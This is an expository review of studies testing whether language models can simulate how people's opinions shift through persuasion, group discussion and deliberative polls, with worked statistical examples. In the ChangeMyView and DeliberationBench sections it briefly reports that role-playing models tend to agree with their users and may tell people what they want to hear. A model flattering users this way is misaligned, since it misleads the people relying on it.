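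The wording of the statement affected some models more than it affected people. Half the participants saw "Everyone should receive Universal Basic Income" and half saw the opposite claim. After reading, support for a basic income fell by similar amounts in both groups (0.43 and 0.36 points). When Gemini-3-Flash-Preview imitated these participants, support fell by 0.54 points with the first version but only 0.05 with the second, a difference that is hidden when the two versions are averaged.

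Detailed personas didn't help much either. Pohl and colleagues removed the demographic details, the personality scores or both from the prompts of three models, and found no consistent effect on how closely the models' average matched people's. This is less surprising because hardly any of those traits predicted how the real participants changed. Some models' simulated changes still depended on the traits. For example, agreeableness predicted the changes that Claude-Opus-4.6 and Qwen3-32B simulated, but not the changes that people made.

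Newer models weren't reliably better. The lightweight Gemini model did at least as well as Claude-Opus-4.6, although larger models within the same family generally made smaller errors. The comments were already public on Reddit, so the models' training data may have included them and people's reactions to them, which would tend to inflate the results.

### Without the real starting stance

All of those predictions started from the person's immediate judgment. When Pohl and colleagues withheld it, each model had to predict the starting stance from the persona and then update that prediction. All six models got the distribution of starting stances wrong, again with too few people at the extremes. Their final stances also differed from people's on average, including those of the five models that had shown no significant bias before.

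This is a problem for simulations that run for many rounds. Even if the first round uses real stances, each later round starts from the model's own predictions, so errors can build up. Pohl and colleagues call this risk *simulation drift*. Suppose each round leaves everyone 10% closer to the middle than real people would be. After five rounds, the simulated people are at 0.9⁵ = 59% of the correct distance from the middle, and after ten rounds, 35%. An error that is hard to notice in one round can therefore determine the result. Pohl and colleagues tested only a single update, so drift is an inference from their results, though a reasonable one.

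In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026), 341 participants rated statements about immigration or about oil and fuel, saw other people's responses, and could then change their own. Twelve models imitated the participants, again starting from their own guesses at the initial ratings. The best model's guesses had a correlation of only 0.31 with the participants' initial ratings, and the models' changes were only weakly related to the participants' changes.

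The models changed their answers more than people did, and in 11 of the 12, the changes correlated more strongly than people's did with the gap between the agent's answer and the average answer it saw. That correlation was about 0.32 for people and averaged 0.47 for the six models that don't reason step by step. Not all the models were biased towards neutral answers, as those that reason step by step gave "strongly disagree" more often than any other answer. All twelve models are openly available, and none is recent.

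### Which replies change a poster's view

When a reply on the ChangeMyView forum changes the original poster's view, the poster answers it with a delta symbol (Δ). Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used these symbols to test whether models can identify the replies that changed the poster's view. They paired each of 3,016 replies that had received a delta with a reply to the same post that hadn't. They left out cases where the poster awarded the delta only after further discussion.

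Eight models then read each post with one reply at a time, took the role of the poster, and judged whether the reply had changed "their" view. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Half of the replies had succeeded, so chance agreement is 50% no matter how often a model predicts success, and κ equals twice the accuracy minus 1. The models' κ ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, which corresponds to accuracies of 54% to 59%.

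Models with similar accuracy made very different kinds of mistakes. Three were *resistant*, meaning they rejected replies that had worked more often than they accepted replies that had failed. Four were *receptive*, with the opposite pattern, and one was about even. GLM-4.7, the most resistant, rejected 62% of the replies that had changed the poster's view and accepted 27% of those that hadn't. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite rejected 16% of the successful replies and accepted 75% of the unsuccessful ones.

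All eight models beat the no-change baseline here because the test pairs each successful reply with a failed one, so predicting that no reply ever works is wrong exactly half the time. If only 5 of every 100 replies on a forum changed the poster's view, and the models' error rates stayed the same, the baseline would make 5 mistakes per 100 replies, GLM-4.7 about 29, and Gemini about 72. Nearly all of GLM-4.7's mistakes would be predictions that failed replies had worked. A model that does slightly better than chance on balanced pairs can therefore be nearly useless for prediction when people mostly don't change their minds.

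The error type also depended on the prompt. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, all eight became resistant. Gemini now missed 76% of the successful replies and wrongly predicted success for only 17% of the unsuccessful ones. Its overall error rate on the balanced pairs barely changed, from 45.6% to 46.8%, but in the example with 5 successes in 100, its mistakes would fall from about 72 to 20. So researchers who use a model to simulate people can get very different levels of open-mindedness by rewording the instructions.

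Chen and colleagues suggest that role-playing makes models more likely to give in to an argument, because it then comes as a message from the user, and models tend to agree with their users. By contrast, people tend to think that others are more easily persuaded than they themselves are.

Longer replies and replies with links were more likely to persuade both people and models. But replies that used different vocabulary from the original post were more likely to persuade people and less likely to persuade models. This difference seems important because a new consideration is often what changes someone's mind. Purely emotional appeals persuaded people 42% of the time and models 24% of the time, but only about 60 of the roughly 6,000 replies were purely emotional. The models' performance did not clearly depend on whether the post was about a fact, a value or a policy.

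The models had no information about the poster beyond the post itself. A delta also doesn't distinguish a small concession from a complete reversal, and a poster may have been persuaded without awarding one, or only later in the conversation. It would help to know how often other people, given the same post and reply, correctly guess the outcome. If they are right 62% of the time, GPT-5.5 is doing quite well. However, the models agreed with each other much more than with the posters, so random behaviour by posters can't fully explain the models' mistakes. The models share a way of judging arguments that differs from the posters' way.

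### Groups of four in conversation

People in the earlier tests read arguments but couldn't reply to them. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) collected conversations among 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four. Each group discussed one of 107 statements, such as "Angels are real" or a claim about tariffs. Participants first gave a private opinion on a six-point scale and explained it. In each of three rounds, they wrote a short public post and then chatted for four minutes with a different member of their group. Then they gave a final private opinion.

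The researchers built a digital twin of each participant from their demographic details, first private opinion, explanation and first public post. They ran the twins in two ways. In *next message prediction*, a twin reads the real conversation up to some point and writes what its human counterpart might say next. In *full dynamics simulation*, the twins talk to each other, and the model generates everything after the first post.

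The same model made consistently larger errors in the full simulation, where it had to respond to simulated history instead of the real one. This comparison is the closest thing here to a direct test of simulation drift. When the researchers also removed the first opinion and post from the memory of an older model, GPT-4o-mini, its groups converged about twice as much.

Chuang and colleagues measured convergence as the change in the standard deviation of a group's four opinions from before the discussion to after it. A negative change means the members' opinions ended up closer together. The researchers then fine-tuned three small models on messages real participants had written and ran the full simulation again. They tested the models on new groups discussing familiar topics and on topics the models hadn't seen in training.

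| Change in the spread of private opinions | New groups | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Human groups | −0.096 | −0.081 |
| No-change baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before → after fine-tuning | −0.345 → −0.062 | −0.468 → −0.116 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, before → after fine-tuning | −0.579 → −0.080 | −0.673 → −0.298 |
| Mistral-7B, before → after fine-tuning | −0.476 → −0.222 | −0.624 → −0.201 |

Before fine-tuning, the simulated groups converged between three and a half and eight times as much as the human ones. Their public posts usually converged too much as well. In one discussion about whether news organisations report well on government leaders, a participant began and ended at "certainly disagree". Her untuned Llama twin's posts became optimistic about fact-checkers and media watchdogs, and it finished at "certainly agree". The fine-tuned twin stayed at "certainly disagree".

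Chuang and colleagues don't report the no-change baseline, but it can be calculated for convergence. If nobody changes their opinion, the spread doesn't change either, so the baseline misses the human figures by 0.096 and 0.081. Three models, each compared on public and private opinions in both tests, give twelve comparisons. The untuned models beat the baseline in one, and the fine-tuned models in seven. Fine-tuned Llama beat it in all four of its comparisons, but the other two fine-tuned models did worse than the baseline on new topics.

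These comparisons are rough. The human groups' public posts converged by 0.08 with a standard error of 0.17, so real discussion may not have brought people's views closer together. The researchers also used examples from the test data to choose which version of each fine-tuned model to keep, which may slightly exaggerate the gains.

After fine-tuning, the average error in predicting how an individual's private opinion would change fell from 1.73 points to 0.90 for Llama on new groups, from 1.48 to 1.09 for Qwen, and from 1.26 to 1.18 for Mistral. A baseline that always predicts no change would have an error equal to the average size of people's changes, which Chuang and colleagues don't report. Fine-tuning might have taught the models something about how people respond to each other, or mainly that people tend to keep their opinions. Learning that people tend to keep their opinions would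 also reduce all of these errors, and a researcher could apply that rule without a language model.

A much simpler model suggests how little people moved. In the DeGroot model, which dates from the 1970s, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of their own and someone else's:

new opinion = α × own opinion + (1 − α) × partner's opinion.

Setting α to 1 gives the no-change baseline. The value that best fitted the private opinions in DEBATE was 0.924 per round, so after three rounds a person's starting opinion keeps a weight of 0.924³ = 0.79. Under this formula, someone who starts at 6 and hears from a partner who stays at 2 would end up at about 5.2. The formula predicted how much each group would converge in the full simulation well.

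But it made public opinions converge by 0.37 on average, compared with 0.08 for humans. This is probably because averaging always pulls opinions together, while real people also change their answers for reasons unrelated to their partner, which spreads opinions out again. A simulated group without this noise could therefore converge too much even if its agents responded to each other exactly as people do on average.

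Chuang and colleagues think that the untuned agents were also too responsive to their partners. The further a partner's opinion was from an agent's own, the more the agent moved towards it, and this relationship was stronger than in people. But the pattern may not show responsiveness, because an agent at 6 can only have partners at 6 or below, so any drift towards the middle will look like movement towards a partner. Drift could also explain the correlation with other people's answers that Proma and colleagues measured. A control like the sealed monologue in the Shin-Kori study could separate drift from responsiveness to others.

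### Where simulated groups end up

If simulated groups agree too readily, they could settle on the middle of their starting opinions or drift towards whatever the model would say without a persona. A researcher can correct for the first fairly easily by spreading the opinions out again, but the second replaces the public's opinion with the model's.

Two findings from 2024 suggest that when language models simulate people in a discussion, the models' own biases affect how the simulated people's views change. Taubenfeld and colleagues had models play supporters of opposing political parties, and found that the model's biases overrode the perspectives it had been told to argue from. When they fine-tuned the model to have different biases, the agents followed the new ones, which is good evidence that the model's own stance was the cause. Earlier that year, a team led by Chuang found that agents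 discussing factual claims drifted towards the scientific consensus because the models were biased towards accurate answers. An agent playing someone who doubts climate change would tend to stop doubting it, which makes it a poor stand-in for a real doubter, who may not change their mind after the same conversation.

Later models still agree with each other too easily. In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza found that debating agents with different personas consistently came to make very similar statements, but the study had no human group for comparison. The untuned models in DEBATE, including one from 2026, also converged too much. The researchers fine-tuned three models, none of them large, and newer frontier models might behave differently.

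It is less clear whether newer models still drift towards their own stance. The best recent evidence may be the Shin-Kori simulation, in which all six models started far apart but finished with a majority for halting construction, even when the agents did not communicate with each other. The models' own leanings seem to have caused this shift, but all the agents had also read the same two summaries, which could have moved them in the same direction.

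The DEBATE results fit less well. In a subset of 39 groups covering seven topics, people's private opinions fell by an average of 0.36 points during the discussion, while those of their untuned Llama twins rose by 0.14. The twins' shifts therefore weren't just larger versions of people's shifts, but the averages don't show which position the twins were moving towards. In the study by Pohl and colleagues, the models may have given neutral answers because they have no strong stance on penalty shootouts, or because developers trained them not to express one. Pohl and colleagues looked for an effect of this later training in one model family, OLMo 3, and found no general trend in accuracy across training stages.

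Researchers could test for drift in current models by asking a model each question without a persona, then simulating groups that start with different mixes of opinion. If groups that start with 80% and 20% in favour both finish close to the model's own answer, the personas no longer affect the outcome. Researchers could then fine-tune the model towards the opposite view, as Taubenfeld and colleagues did, and repeat the test to see whether the groups' conclusions shift too.

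## Forecasting average opinion shifts across experiments

Language models are much better at forecasting how far a message shifts a group's average opinion than how far it shifts each person's. Forecasting the average doesn't require predicting who will change their mind, and most of the noise in individual answers cancels out.

Researchers usually measure such a shift with a randomized experiment. They show a message to some participants, chosen at random, and then ask everyone the same question. If support for a rent law averages 58 out of 100 among people who read a message about it and 55 among the others, the *average treatment effect* is 3 points. Each participant answers only once, but because the message was assigned at random, the difference between the groups estimates the average shift it caused. Participants reflect only a little, often doing no more than reading a short text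 alone.

### Seventy survey experiments

The best-known test, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), used 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans under each experimental condition, then compared the average answers between conditions to get predicted effects. These correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, accounting for about 72% of the variation, and human forecasters did no better.

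GPT-4's training data might have included reports of some of these experiments. The researchers therefore also scored its predictions for just the studies that had not been published or posted before the training data ended. The correlation remained high, so recall can't explain it.

The researchers also tested GPT-4 on megastudies, each of which compares many interventions. In the version of the paper later published in *Nature*, which covers 15 megastudies, the correlation was lower than for the survey experiments but comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts. Megastudies may be the more relevant test for someone choosing between messages on one topic, because part of the correlation across 70 unrelated experiments can come from predicting which kinds of experiment tend to produce large effects.

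GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of the effects. In a commentary on the *Nature* paper, Steve Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4's estimates were around twice as big as the real effects. He also notes that combining its predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than either alone.

### Right order, wrong size

Suppose four messages raise support for a rent law by different amounts, and a model predicts exactly twice the real shift for each.

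| Message | Actual shift | Forecast | Error of the forecast | Error of the no-change baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Average | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The forecast ranks the messages perfectly and has a correlation of 1 with the real shifts. Yet its mean absolute error is 3 points, the same as predicting no shift for every message. Doubling any set of shifts gives the same error as this baseline, because |2x − x| = |0 − x|. If the model also makes random errors, it will on average do worse than the baseline.

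A campaign that can afford only one leaflet would correctly choose message D using the forecast. But a campaign that used the forecast to find every message that shifts opinion by at least 4 points on average would print B, C and D, although only D meets that threshold.

Testing one message on real people would let the campaign correct its other forecasts only if the model exaggerates every message's effect by the same factor. In that case, if the forecast for message A turned out to be twice the measured effect, the campaign could halve the other three forecasts.

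### Simulated people who moved when real people didn't

In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) tried to get people to act in more environmentally friendly ways, especially by using less single-use plastic. About 1,200 American adults either read a fixed statement or chatted for up to five rounds with a language model, and some of the chatbots adapted to the person. The messages used one of four strategies, such as asking people to imagine their future selves or appealing to their sense of right and wrong.

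Doudkin and colleagues ran the same experiment on 1,200 simulated participants, built from the real participants' traits, and on 1,200 synthetic ones with invented careers, hobbies and climate views. Both artificial groups changed their stance significantly, while the real participants' stance barely shifted. The researchers call this gap the "synthetic persuasion paradox". The simulated participants came closer to the human results than the synthetic ones but still overestimated the effects.

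Halving the forecast wouldn't help here. If the real shift is 0.2 points and the simulated one is 6, the forecast has to be divided by 30, which nobody could know without running the human experiment. A good ranking is also of little use when every real effect is close to zero. The chat format may have made the problem worse, since the ChangeMyView tests suggested that models playing a role tend to give in to whoever is talking to them.

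A much larger comparison also suggests that the errors don't follow a fixed ratio. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used an experiment that tested 11 climate interventions on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three small models predicted each person's belief in climate change, support for climate policy and environmental action, each on a scale of 0 to 100.

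The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, only slightly more than the 23 to 24 points for two ordinary regressions fitted to human data. But their predictions of the interventions' average effects were off by about 9 points, roughly twice the regressions' error. If the real effects averaged less than about 9 points, predicting no effect would have been more accurate.

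A model can predict people's answers closely and still get the effect of a message wrong. Suppose people average 60 without a message and 62 with it. A model that predicts 58 and 66 is close on both averages, but its estimate of the effect is 8 points instead of 2. Predictions of 45 and 47 would be much further from the averages but would give exactly the right effect.

Choosing a prompt by how realistic its answers look is risky. Li and Ji selected prompts using only data from people who had received no intervention, as a researcher would have to do before running an experiment. Including answers from similar people in the prompt gave the most accurate individual predictions, but it increased the error in the predicted effect of the intervention in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of environmental action, that error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.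 Asking the models to reason from a psychological theory of how values lead to action made the predicted effects more accurate in 8 of the 9 combinations, though it didn't consistently improve the individual predictions.

Much of the difficulty was in predicting actions. Belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with environmental action among the real participants, but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers. The simulations seem to overstate how often people who are persuaded go on to act. When Li and Ji rewrote three of the interventions to argue the opposite way, the predicted effects on attitudes generally fell, as expected, but the effects on action showed no consistent pattern. Forecasting opinions after reflection doesn't require predicting actions, which was the harder part.

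Some field experiments, which measure behaviour in ordinary life, are easier to predict. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy in predicting the outcomes of 276 experiments from the economics literature. The method performed poorly on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which are common subjects of public deliberation.

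### Which groups respond more

An average can hide large differences between groups. A message that shifts tenants' opinions by 6 points and homeowners' by 1 has *heterogeneous treatment effects*, and a campaign may care more about that difference than about the average.

In his MIT dissertation, *Language Models as Opinion Models*, Brannon (2025) forecast effects in 28 randomized experiments. Without any training on the experiment in question, his methods predicted how effects differed between people better than a combination of strong baselines did, and they also predicted average effects well. Fine-tuning the models on news coverage from the time of the experiments raised performance to more than three times the baseline. This is a large improvement, but the forecasts could still be inaccurate in absolute terms if the baseline was weak.

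The gains also weakened when Brannon tested the models on experiments and demographic groups he had left out of training. He takes this as support for theories in which persuasion depends on context. If that's right, a model trained on last year's messages about rent may not predict how tenants will react to this year's.

Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, had more success with unseen studies. They fine-tuned two models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments, and the better model's answers were 13% closer than GPT-4o's to the distribution of people's answers in new studies. But this measures how realistic the answers are, and Li and Ji's results show that a model can give realistic answers without accurately predicting an experiment's effects.

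GPT-4's forecasts in the *Nature* paper were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples, according to Bickley, but Pew found that synthetic surveys were especially error-prone for Republicans. The studies used different models and questions, but it's also quite possible for a model to misjudge what a group thinks and still predict how much a message will shift the group's opinion.

### Experiments on digital twins

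A researcher with a digital twin of every member of a survey panel could run an experiment on the twins before running it on the panel. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset for building such twins. The dataset contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions, collected over four sessions that took each person about two and a half hours in total. The questions cover personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences, and include 16 classic experiments on judgment.

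The fourth session measures the retest ceiling. Two weeks after the third, participants answered 88 of the questions again, under the same experimental conditions as before. For numerical questions, Toubia and colleagues define

accuracy = 1 − |first answer − second answer| / range of the scale.

Someone who answers 5 and then 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 1 − 1/6 = 83%. On average, people reproduced their own answers with 81.7% accuracy. The twins predicted the first answers with 71.7% accuracy, or about 88% of that figure. But random answers would have scored 59.2%, so the twins closed only (71.7 − 59.2)/(81.7 − 59.2) = 56% of the gap between random answers and people's own accuracy.

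People's inconsistency limits how accurately individuals can be predicted, but averages are much more stable. In a shopping task with 40 products, the average demand curves from the third and fourth sessions were practically indistinguishable. So inconsistency can't explain much of a forecaster's error about a group's average.

The twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in the human data. In one experiment, people guess how many African countries are in the United Nations after seeing a high or low number, which pulls their guesses towards it. The twins showed no such effect because 98.8% of them gave the correct answer, 54, compared with about 10% of people. Another experiment offered a vaccine that had a 5% chance of killing the person who took it but prevented a flu that had a 10% chance of killing those who caught it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine,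 compared with only 4% of the twins.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then gave people from this panel and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The twins were 74.8% accurate, compared with 74.6% for a persona prompt with 14 demographic facts and 73.4% for the model with no personal information. The twins' average answer missed the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues note is roughly the error to expect from asking ten people.

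The paper describes five distortions in digital twins. The twins differ too little from one another and stay close to the underlying model (*insufficient individuation*). They answer more like a demographic profile than like the person they represent (*stereotyping*), and they are more accurate for some groups than for others (*representation bias*). They lean systematically towards certain views, such as a more favourable view of technology (*ideological bias*), and they are better informed and more rational than people (*hyper-rationality*).

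Hyper-rationality can make a forecast of a shift too small. Telling people how many African countries are in the UN could correct the answers of about 90% of them, but only about 1% of their simulated twins, because the other twins already know the number. A simulated briefing would therefore have almost no effect. The simulated chats about plastic had too large an effect, so a researcher who learned from that study to shrink every forecast would make this one even less accurate.

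Better data about each person can reduce some of the distortions. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) reports that simulations built from people's own accounts agreed more with those people than with the underlying model, unlike the twins that Peng and colleagues tested. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins from a long-running German household survey and reached 78.8% accuracy. Their best correlation between twins and people was 0.59, compared with 0.20 for Peng and colleagues. However, they tested the twins on other questions from the same survey, which is probably easier than predicting answers to new studies.

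Newer models have made uneven progress on the experiments. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested six more models, none of them a frontier model, on the Twin-2K-500 data. The best reproduced 11 of the 16 effects and the worst only 5. Accuracy on individual answers was at most 72%.

### From one message to a weekend of discussion

A persuasive message pushes opinion in one direction, but a deliberative poll presents arguments for both sides, whose effects partly cancel out. Suppose the case for a rent law would raise support by 6 points, the case against would lower it by 5, and the two effects add up. Support then rises by 1 point. If a model exaggerates the first effect 1.8 times and the second 2.2 times, it predicts a shift of 10.8 − 11.0 = −0.2 points. The model predicts the direction of each effect correctly and exaggerates both by a similar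 amount, but it predicts that support will fall when it actually rises.

Something like this may have happened in the Shin-Kori simulation, where reading both sides' summaries moved the agents in the opposite direction from the real panel in five of the six models.

Deliberation also lasts much longer than reading a leaflet, and people can put questions to experts. Someone who finds a leaflet convincing may hear a good objection to it the next morning. A model could therefore predict first reactions very well without having learned anything about which arguments still persuade people after a weekend of hearing objections. Still, the results of Hewitt and colleagues give some reason to use models to choose which arguments to test on people before writing a briefing, because this only requires ranking the arguments.

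Researchers could test whether models' skill at forecasting average opinion shifts carries over to deliberation. In the two online polls that Goyal and colleagues analysed, both deliberators and a control group answered 115 questions. A model could predict how much deliberation shifted the average answer to each question, beyond any change among the controls. The researchers would then report the correlation between predicted and actual shifts, the ratio of predicted to actual shifts, and the error from predicting no change. Current models may have been trained on the results of both polls, so it would be better to record the forecasts before a new poll.

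## Whether models' own views match deliberated opinion

Simulated citizens can drift towards the opinion of the model that plays them. If the model's opinion matched the one real people reach after deliberating, this drift would do less harm, and a developer could skip the simulation and ask the model directly. The Shin-Kori agents ended up on the opposite side from the real panel, but this is evidence from only one poll.

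### Talking to a model and talking to other citizens

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) made a broader comparison, using 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Twenty-nine proposals, on taxes, benefits, voting or energy, came from three polls called America in One Room. The other 36, on how chatbots should behave, came from the American part of the 2023 poll on generative AI that Goyal and colleagues analysed.

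The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans, who rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, chatted with one of six models, and rated the proposals again. Three quarters of the participants discussed the topic and the rest discussed travel. The researchers did not instruct the models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to persuade anyone. The policy chats averaged ten minutes, and about 44% of the people in them said their views had changed.

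Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chats. The link was statistically significant both for the America in One Room proposals (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). Hewitt and colleagues show the correlations only in charts. If their tests treat each proposal as a separate data point, these p-values imply a correlation of about 0.43 in each set, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.7. At 0.43, the shifts in the polls would account for less than a fifth of the variation in the shifts after the chats. The true correlation may be stronger, because noise in both sets of averages lowers the measured one. But support for proposals on the same topic probably shifts together, which makes the estimate less certain than the interval suggests.

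The researchers found no significant link among the people who discussed travel, which suggests that the result doesn't come from answering a survey twice. But this group had only about 85 people per topic, compared with about 255 who discussed the policies, so a weak link would have been harder to detect. The travel group also had no reason to keep thinking about the proposals, so some of the effect could come from spending ten minutes on the topic, whatever the model wrote. Researchers could measure how much by adding a group who write down their own thoughts about the proposals for ten minutes.

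The link also held within groups defined by party and by starting opinion. The six models shifted people's opinions in similar ways. Their effects differed significantly only on emissions targets, and that difference was no longer significant after a correction for testing many topics.

However, the chats didn't bring opposing groups together as the polls had. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but barely changed after the chats (+0.03). The overall spread of opinions fell in the polls and grew slightly after the chats, though not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely than a political opponent to tell people what they want to hear. A researcher who used the chats as a stand-in for deliberation might get the direction of the average shift right but be wrong about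 whether the parties had moved closer.

### Why the shifts might agree

One explanation is that the models gave people much the same information as the polls' briefing materials. Anyone who asks a competent source about ranked-choice voting will probably hear the same few arguments. Researchers could test this by having some people read only the briefing and others chat with a model that is allowed to ask questions but not to supply facts. If the briefing produced the same pattern of shifts and the questions didn't, information would be the likely cause.

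Models and deliberators may also lean in the same political direction. Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) tested ten models in *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs* and found that most favoured progressive and collectivist positions. Deliberation sometimes shifts people that way too, as in the European poll that Sanders studied.

If deliberation and chats with models both shift opinion in the same political direction, their effects could correlate across proposals even if the models added nothing useful on particular proposals. Suppose deliberation raises support for left-wing proposals by about 0.5 points and lowers it for right-wing ones by the same amount, while chats shift support by 0.2 points in the same directions. The correlation across all the proposals would be high, even if the sizes of the shifts were unrelated within each group.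 Researchers can check for this by calculating the correlation separately for each group and by looking at proposals where deliberation shifted opinion against the models' political lean.

The chatbot proposals are some evidence against this explanation, since wanting a chatbot to be predictable isn't obviously a left-wing or right-wing position. But developers may have trained their models to favour caution and openness with users, and deliberators may happen to favour them too.

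The models may also have learned the poll results in training, since all four polls took place before any of the six models was released. A model could then cite a poll or argue for the side it had learned informed citizens prefer. This seems less likely to explain much here, because the poll results would have to influence people through a short conversation. Researchers could check by searching the chats for mentions of the polls or by repeating the experiment with newer polls.

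All three could be partly true. Even if the information explanation is right, people could be moving in the same direction for bad reasons. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, point out that a model might move people that way with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side. They regard a zero or negative correlation as a warning but don't want developers to train models towards a perfect one, partly because a different random sample of citizens might have changed their minds differently.

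They also plan to make the test cheaper by replacing the human participants with simulated users, once they have validated the method on experimental data. They would run a human experiment only if the simulation gave an unusual result. But simulated people can change their stance when real people barely do, as Doudkin and colleagues found with messages about plastic. If a simulation wrongly gave a normal result, nobody would run the human experiment that could reveal the mistake.

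### From 65 proposals to one

A positive correlation across proposals says little about any single one. If the shifts in the polls and after the chats both follow bell curves centred on zero, with a correlation r between them, then

share of proposals that shift in the same direction = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

With r = 0.43, someone who used the chats to guess which way deliberation would shift opinion on a particular tax would be right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

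The correlation also leaves out the average shift. If three proposals gain 1, 2 and 3 points after chats but lose 3, 2 and 1 points after deliberation, the correlation is perfect even though each proposal moved in opposite directions in the two settings.

*DeliberationBench* measures how people's ratings changed, not how the models would rate the proposals, which is a more basic problem for a developer who wants to use the model's own opinion. Suppose people's average rating starts at 5.0, and rises to 5.3 after a chat with a model and to 5.6 after a deliberative poll. The model might rate the proposal 9. It would have shifted people in the right direction, but using its rating in place of theirs would give an error of 3.4 points, while the no-change baseline would be off by only 0.6. Researchers could easily measure this error by asking the models to rate all 65 proposals and comparing their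 ratings with people's averages after deliberation.

### Whether reasons and preferences fit together

A model could also agree with a panel's conclusion while rejecting the panel's reasons, or accept the reasons and prefer a different policy. The *deliberative reason index* (DRI) measures such mismatches. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) used it to study 19 deliberative forums, including a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. Jurors rated their agreement with statements about the road, including one about whether its erosion was damaging coral reefs. They also ranked five options, from sealing the road to closing it.

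For each pair of members, the researcher calculates how similar their answers to the statements are, and how similar their rankings are, both as correlations between −1 and 1. The index depends on the gap between those correlations:

DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap over all pairs).

Here is an invented jury of three:

| Pair | Similarity of reasons | Similarity of rankings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
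| Ann and Cath | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Ben and Cath | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The average gap is 0.4, so the DRI is 0.2. Ann and Ben want different things done with the road, which makes sense because they also disagree about the reefs and the tourists. Ann and Cath share most of their reasons, yet their rankings are unrelated. If discussion helps Cath see which option fits her reasons, the index will rise even if Ben never changes his mind. Niemeyer and colleagues found that it rose during deliberation in the vast majority of forums.

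Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, describes a 2025 study in which Kreia Umbelino and Veri gave surveys of this kind to 54 models. They compared the models' answers with those of 526 people who had finished deliberating in 24 cases. People averaged 0.34 and models 0.18, which correspond to average gaps of 0.33 and 0.41 by the formula above. People did better in 19 of the 24 cases. But only 23 models consistently did worse than people, and the other 31 were about level with them on average. Newer models and those built to reason step by step weren't systematically better.

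The comparison disadvantaged the models because they answered without deliberating. The people had just deliberated with the others in their case, and may have developed a shared way of thinking about the issue that an outsider would lack. In 12 citizens' assemblies that Flechtner examined, deliberation raised the index by about 0.10. If the rise was similar in these 24 cases, people would have scored about 0.24 beforehand, and more than half of their lead over the models would come from deliberation. People who took the survey but never attended would be a fairer comparison.

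A high score wouldn't make a model a good replacement for the panel either. Ben is highly consistent with Ann, but anyone who used his ranking instead of hers would recommend nearly the opposite policy. Researchers have to compare the rankings themselves to find out whether a model's conclusions match a panel's.

Letting models discuss the issue first didn't help much. Flechtner reports that groups of five agents discussed the same 12 topics as the assemblies. The agents scored almost the same as people on an automated measure of respect, justification and engagement (2.94 against 2.98 out of 4). But even when the prompt spelled out the norms of good deliberation, the agents' DRI rose by only about 0.03. It rose most on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, and fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala.

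Before the discussions, the agents' answers also differed from one another only about a third as much as people's did. In a pilot of 60 discussions, the agents had personas based on groups of real participants with similar views. Their starting answers were more varied than people's, but the DRI still didn't rise. After discussion, these agents agreed more about the reasons but no more about the policies, whereas in the human assemblies agreement about policies rose the most.

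### Asking a model to reconsider

The simplest way to imitate reflection is to tell a model to think again. Kour and colleagues did this with questions on 20 topics, such as surrogacy, immigration and free speech. Each model first answered directly. In a separate run, it wrote out its reasoning before answering, then reviewed that reasoning and answered again. The researchers scored the answers from −1 to 1, with 0 as neutral, and put each question to each model five times.

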